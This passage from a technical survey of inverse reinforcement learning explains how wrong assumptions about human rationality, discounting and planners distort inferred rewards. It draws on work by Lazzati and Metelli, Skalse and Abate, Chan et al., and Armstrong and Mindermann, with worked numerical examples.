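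More recordings of this expert would not expose the error, because an optimal expert could have behaved identically. Sometimes a wrong model leaves no feasible reward, which is a useful warning. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, an MCE expert with $\alpha = 1$ never plays one of the three actions more than $e \approx 2.7$ times as often as another, so no reward explains an expert who always plays $a_1$. But there is no such warning when a wrong model leaves a small, non-empty set of feasible rewards.

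### What a stricter assumption costs

Lazzati and Metelli discuss this trade-off using recordings of a driver trying to demonstrate safe driving. The learner could assume that the driver is optimal, an MCE expert, or at most $t$ worse than optimal. Every reward function that is feasible for an optimal driver is also feasible for a $t$-suboptimal one, so the feasible set for the optimal driver never has higher uninformativeness, whatever the application.

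If the uninformativeness is too high, the learner can collect more feedback, which Lazzati and Metelli prefer, or adopt a stricter assumption. A stricter assumption reduces the error the learner can measure but risks a larger misspecification error that it cannot measure. They accept that risk if the assumption seems realistic enough. If no realistic assumption lowers the uninformativeness enough, they conclude that the data cannot support the application.

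The user judges what counts as realistic, but can repeat the calculation under several models to see how much the result depends on that judgement. Suppose a person plays the three actions 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

| Assumption about the person | Worst-case loss, task A | Worst-case loss, task B | Estimate of $r_2 - r_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal | 0 | 0 | 0, exactly |
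| MCE with $\alpha = 1$ | 0 | 0 | 0.41, exactly |
| MCE with $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 ± 0.10 |
| Loses at most 0.2 on average | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.17 ± 0.83 |
| Plays the best action most often, other errors arbitrary | 0 | 0.5 | 0 ± 1 |

The top two rows give different exact values for $r_2 - r_3$, so at least one is wrong. A learner that cannot decide between these two models can take the union of their feasible sets. Its estimate is then 0.20 ± 0.20, and in task B it can play $a_2$ without loss under either model. The last row shows how much the zero loss in task B depends on the assumption that people make worse mistakes less often. If this person picks $a_2$ more often than $a_3$ only because it is easier to reach, the target could be $(1, 0, 0.9)$, and playing $a_2$ would lose 0.9.

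### Errors that a model can absorb

A wrong model of the person can still lead to the right conclusion, and Skalse and Abate work out which errors are harmless. Let $f$ be the assumed model and $g$ the way the person really behaves, both functions from rewards to policies. The learner observes $g(r^\star)$ and finds a reward $\hat r$ such that $f(\hat r) = g(r^\star)$. The model $f$ is robust to this error if $\hat r$ is always equivalent to $r^\star$ for the purpose at hand, for instance because both have the same optimal policies. The definition also requires that $f$ can produce any policy the person might follow, and that the learner would find an equivalent reward if $f$ were correct.

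When $f$ meets this last requirement, it is robust to $g \neq f$ exactly when

$$g(r) = f(t(r)) \quad \text{for every } r,$$

where $t$ replaces each reward with an equivalent one. In other words, the person behaves as the model predicts for somebody with equivalent preferences. The learner then finds a reward equivalent to $t(r^\star)$, which is equivalent to $r^\star$.

A model can tolerate errors only if it infers more from the behaviour than the application needs. A Boltzmann policy reveals the scale of the reward, which does not affect the ranking of policies, and an error in $\beta$ changes only the inferred scale. An optimal expert who plays every optimal action reveals only which actions are optimal, so if the learner needs exactly that information, the model cannot tolerate errors.

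| Assumed model | Errors it tolerates if the learner needs the optimal policies | Errors it tolerates if the learner needs the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | any, if the person tries every action and plays the optimal ones most often | a wrong $\beta$ |
| MCE | a wrong $\alpha$, and others with no simple description | a wrong $\alpha$ |
| Optimal expert | none | none |

The wrong $\beta$ or $\alpha$ may even vary with the person's reward. These conditions are necessary and sufficient, so any other error produces a wrong answer for at least some target reward.

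Even confusing the two noisy models can do harm. Suppose a diner can order a set dinner worth 0.1, or ask for a menu of ten dishes, each worth 0, and choose one a step later. The set dinner is better, but an MCE diner with $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 1/2$ values the freedom to choose at random from the menu at $0.5 \log 10 \approx 1.15$, and so asks for the menu 74% of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann choice with $\beta = 1$ infers that the menu is better by 1.05.

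### A slightly wrong discount factor

Skalse and Abate also measure the error in the learned reward, using a STARC distance that runs from 0 to 1. They prove that if shaping leaves a model's behaviour unchanged, as it does for all three standard models, then any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to a distance of at least about 0.5. The only other condition is that the agent's actions affect where it goes.

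In this version of the earlier choice between a direct route and a detour through $s_1$, the direct route has a reward of 0, and the detour has a reward of $a$ for the first step and $b$ for the second. The person is a Boltzmann chooser with $\beta = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.8, and the target reward has $a = 0$ and $b = 0.5$. The detour is worth $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, so the person takes it about 60% of the time.

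The learner correctly infers the value of 0.4 from this rate but assumes a discount factor of 0.9, so it accepts every reward with $a + 0.9b = 0.4$. The target does not satisfy this equation, but the nearby reward $a = 0$, $b = 0.44$ does, and so does $a = -8.6$, $b = 10$. At the person's actual discount factor, this last reward makes the detour worth $-8.6 + 8 = -0.6$, so the direct route looks better. A learner that assumed 0.801 could make the same mistake with $a = -800.6$ and $b = 1000$.

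The theorem compares the learned and target rewards under the same discount factor. If the learner also plans with a discount factor of 0.9, its two errors cancel, because every reward it accepts makes the detour worth 0.4 at that discount factor. The errors always cancel with a Boltzmann model in an unchanged environment, since the best action under the learned reward is the one the person takes most often. They cause problems when somebody corrects the discount factor or moves the reward to a new environment.

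As before, limits on the size of rewards reduce the possible error, but they help less when rewards are distant. A reward of 1 that is six steps away is worth 0.53 now at a discount factor of 0.9, but only 0.26 at 0.8. If a person whose discount factor is 0.8 takes a reward of 0.3 now instead, a learner that assumes a factor of 0.9 and optimal choices infers that the later reward is at most 0.56.

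Skalse and Abate give other restrictions that rule out their counterexamples, such as allowing only one transition to have a reward. But the target reward function has to satisfy the restriction, and other errors may remain.

They prove a matching result for wrong transition probabilities when rewards may depend on the next state. A simpler error can arise even when rewards don't depend on the next state. Suppose somebody swaps the levers in the cold room and the animal hasn't noticed. It pulls "cross" and stays in the cold. A learner that assumes the animal is optimal and knows what each lever does infers that pulling "cross" in the cold room is at least half as rewarding as staying in the warm one, when the true rewards are 0 and 1 respectively.

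Small departures from the assumed policy can also reverse the inferred preferences. With $\beta = 1$, a person with the reward $(0.01, 0, 0)$ plays $a_1$ 33.6% of the time and $a_2$ 33.2% of the time, and with the reward $(0, 0.01, 0)$ the two percentages swap. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous behavioural model maps some pairs of opposite rewards to almost identical policies. Requiring large rewards does not help, since $(1, 0.99, 0.99)$ and $(0.99, 1, 0.99)$ are just as hard to tell apart. Confusing these two loses only 0.01 of reward in the three-action example, but the STARC distance does not reflect how small this loss is.

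### People whose preferences change with time

An exponential discount factor may be the wrong kind of model. Behavioural scientists have found that hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward $t$ steps away a weight of $1/(1+kt)$, fits people's choices better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies what a learner can infer from people who discount this way.

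In their example, buying a gym membership gives a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home 0. With $k = 1$, the full plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$ at the start, so buying and then exercising looks best. After the purchase, however, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so going home looks better, a kind of reversal that only exponential discounting rules out.

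The person's behavior depends on how they handle the reversal. The table also shows what a learner would conclude if it assumed the person was optimal, with an exponential discount factor of 0.9, and knew that going home is worth 0.

| Person | Behaviour | The learner's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute: sticks to the original plan | buys, then exercises | the target reward fits |
| Naïve: plans afresh at each step and does not foresee the reversal | buys, then goes home | paying the fee is not unpleasant |
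| Sophisticated: foresees the reversal | goes home at once | the full plan is worth 0 or less |

The last two conclusions are false. The fee has a reward of −1, and at a discount factor of 0.9 the full plan is worth $-1 - 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9$.

Even with the right model of the person, the reward remains ambiguous. Skalse and Abate prove that a noisy naïve or sophisticated person's policy determines the reward up to a modified form of shaping, in which all the person's Q-values in a state shift by the same amount. This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of the same person in the same environment, but it can matter if the learner wants to advise them on what a patient person with their tastes would do.

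Suppose the reward for buying rises by 12.5, and the rewards for exercising and for going home after the purchase each fall by 25. At the start, the person gives those later rewards half weight, so the changes cancel and all three types behave as before. With a discount factor of 0.9, however, the value of the full plan falls by $22.5 - 12.5 = 10$, from 8.9 to −1.1. The same behaviour is therefore consistent with both advice to join the gym and advice to go home.

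Skalse and Abate prove that such pairs of rewards exist for every target reward in almost any environment with a bounded number of steps, if the two discounting rules weight the next step differently. Like the earlier counterexamples, these pairs may need large changes to the reward. Here, a change of this kind would have to shift the later rewards by at least about 22 to reverse the advice.

### Predictable mistakes can be informative

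Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that some kinds and amounts of irrationality let the learner infer a person's reward better than perfect rationality did. This held in all three of their environments, as long as the learner knew the correct model of the person. They had expected a perfectly rational person to reveal the most.

Their explanation uses mutual information, the expected information gain from watching the person. For example, suppose the left road gives a reward of $x$ now, and the right road gives $y$ now and 10 at the next step, where $x$ and $y$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A rational person with a discount factor of 0.9 always turns right, so the learner gains no information about $x$ and $y$. A myopic person, who considers only the present step, takes the road with the larger immediate reward, so the learner gains one bit of information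 about $x$ and $y$. Chan and colleagues prove that some irrationalities are arbitrarily more informative than rational behaviour.

The advantage depends on the learner knowing how the person is irrational. If the learner assumes the myopic person is rational, it rules out the target reward when the person turns left. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues also found large errors when the model was wrong, and that these errors shrank as the model improved. Chan and colleagues are optimistic because they think it is probably easier to learn how people are irrational than to make them rational.

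### Can behaviour reveal the model as well?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a reason to doubt that a learner could do this from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a pair $(p, r)$, where $r$ is the reward and the planner $p$ turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The learner sees only the policy $\pi = p(r)$ and has to recover both $p$ and $r$.

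Without assumptions about the planner, every reward fits every policy, because a planner that ignores its input and always outputs $\pi$ is compatible with any $r$. Unlike with the ambiguities discussed earlier, watching the person in more environments may not help. In task A, the feasible set is again the whole cube, so the learner can do no better than pick an action at random, which has a worst-case loss of 2/3.

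A natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair. Any pair that fits the behaviour generates $\pi$, so it cannot be much simpler than $\pi$ itself. Several absurd pairs come close to this minimum:

- a planner that always outputs $\pi$, with a reward of zero everywhere;
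- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else;
- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

The reward in the second pair is the same as Lazzati and Metelli's centroid for an optimal expert. Simplicity also fails to separate the true pair $(p, r)$ from $(-p, -r)$, which describes a person who wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way, because flipping both signs adds only a few symbols to the description.

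These results assume a programming language in which operations such as flipping a sign are short. A contrived language could make the true pair the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic pair is much more complex than the absurd ones because it has to specify the size of every bias. For example, it has to account for irrelevant numbers influencing what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They present this claim as a conjecture, but the mirror-image problem does not depend on it.

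Armstrong and Mindermann do not consider the task hopeless, because people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. People must therefore share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few modest ones will be enough. In the three-action example, assuming only that the person loses at most 0.2 leaves 53% of the cube, compared with 33% if the person is assumed to be perfectly optimal. This weaker assumption already excludes the mirror image of $(1,0,0)$, under which $a_1$ would be the worst action by a full point.

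Skalse and Abate suggest combining demonstrations with other kinds of feedback. This can help, but answers to questions are also behaviour, so a learner still has to assume something about how those answers relate to the reward. At a minimum, it has to assume that people do not systematically say the opposite of what they want.

Others have tried to learn the planner. Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, including myopia and hyperbolic discounting. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) used a far more flexible planner. In one version, it started as noisily rational and then adapted to the person. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a promising first try, though Skalse and Abate report that Shah's team ran into significant practical difficulties.

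If the learner considers only a few possible planners, observing a person in a new environment can decide between explanations of their behavior. Someone who buys a gym membership and then goes home may be a naïve planner who wants to be fit, or an exponential discounter who enjoys paying fees. If the learner offers this person a chance to pay the fee and get nothing in return, the naïve planner would refuse and the exponential discounter would accept, so a refusal rules out the second explanation. But if the learner allows any planner at all, some planner can still reconcile the refusal with a love of fees.
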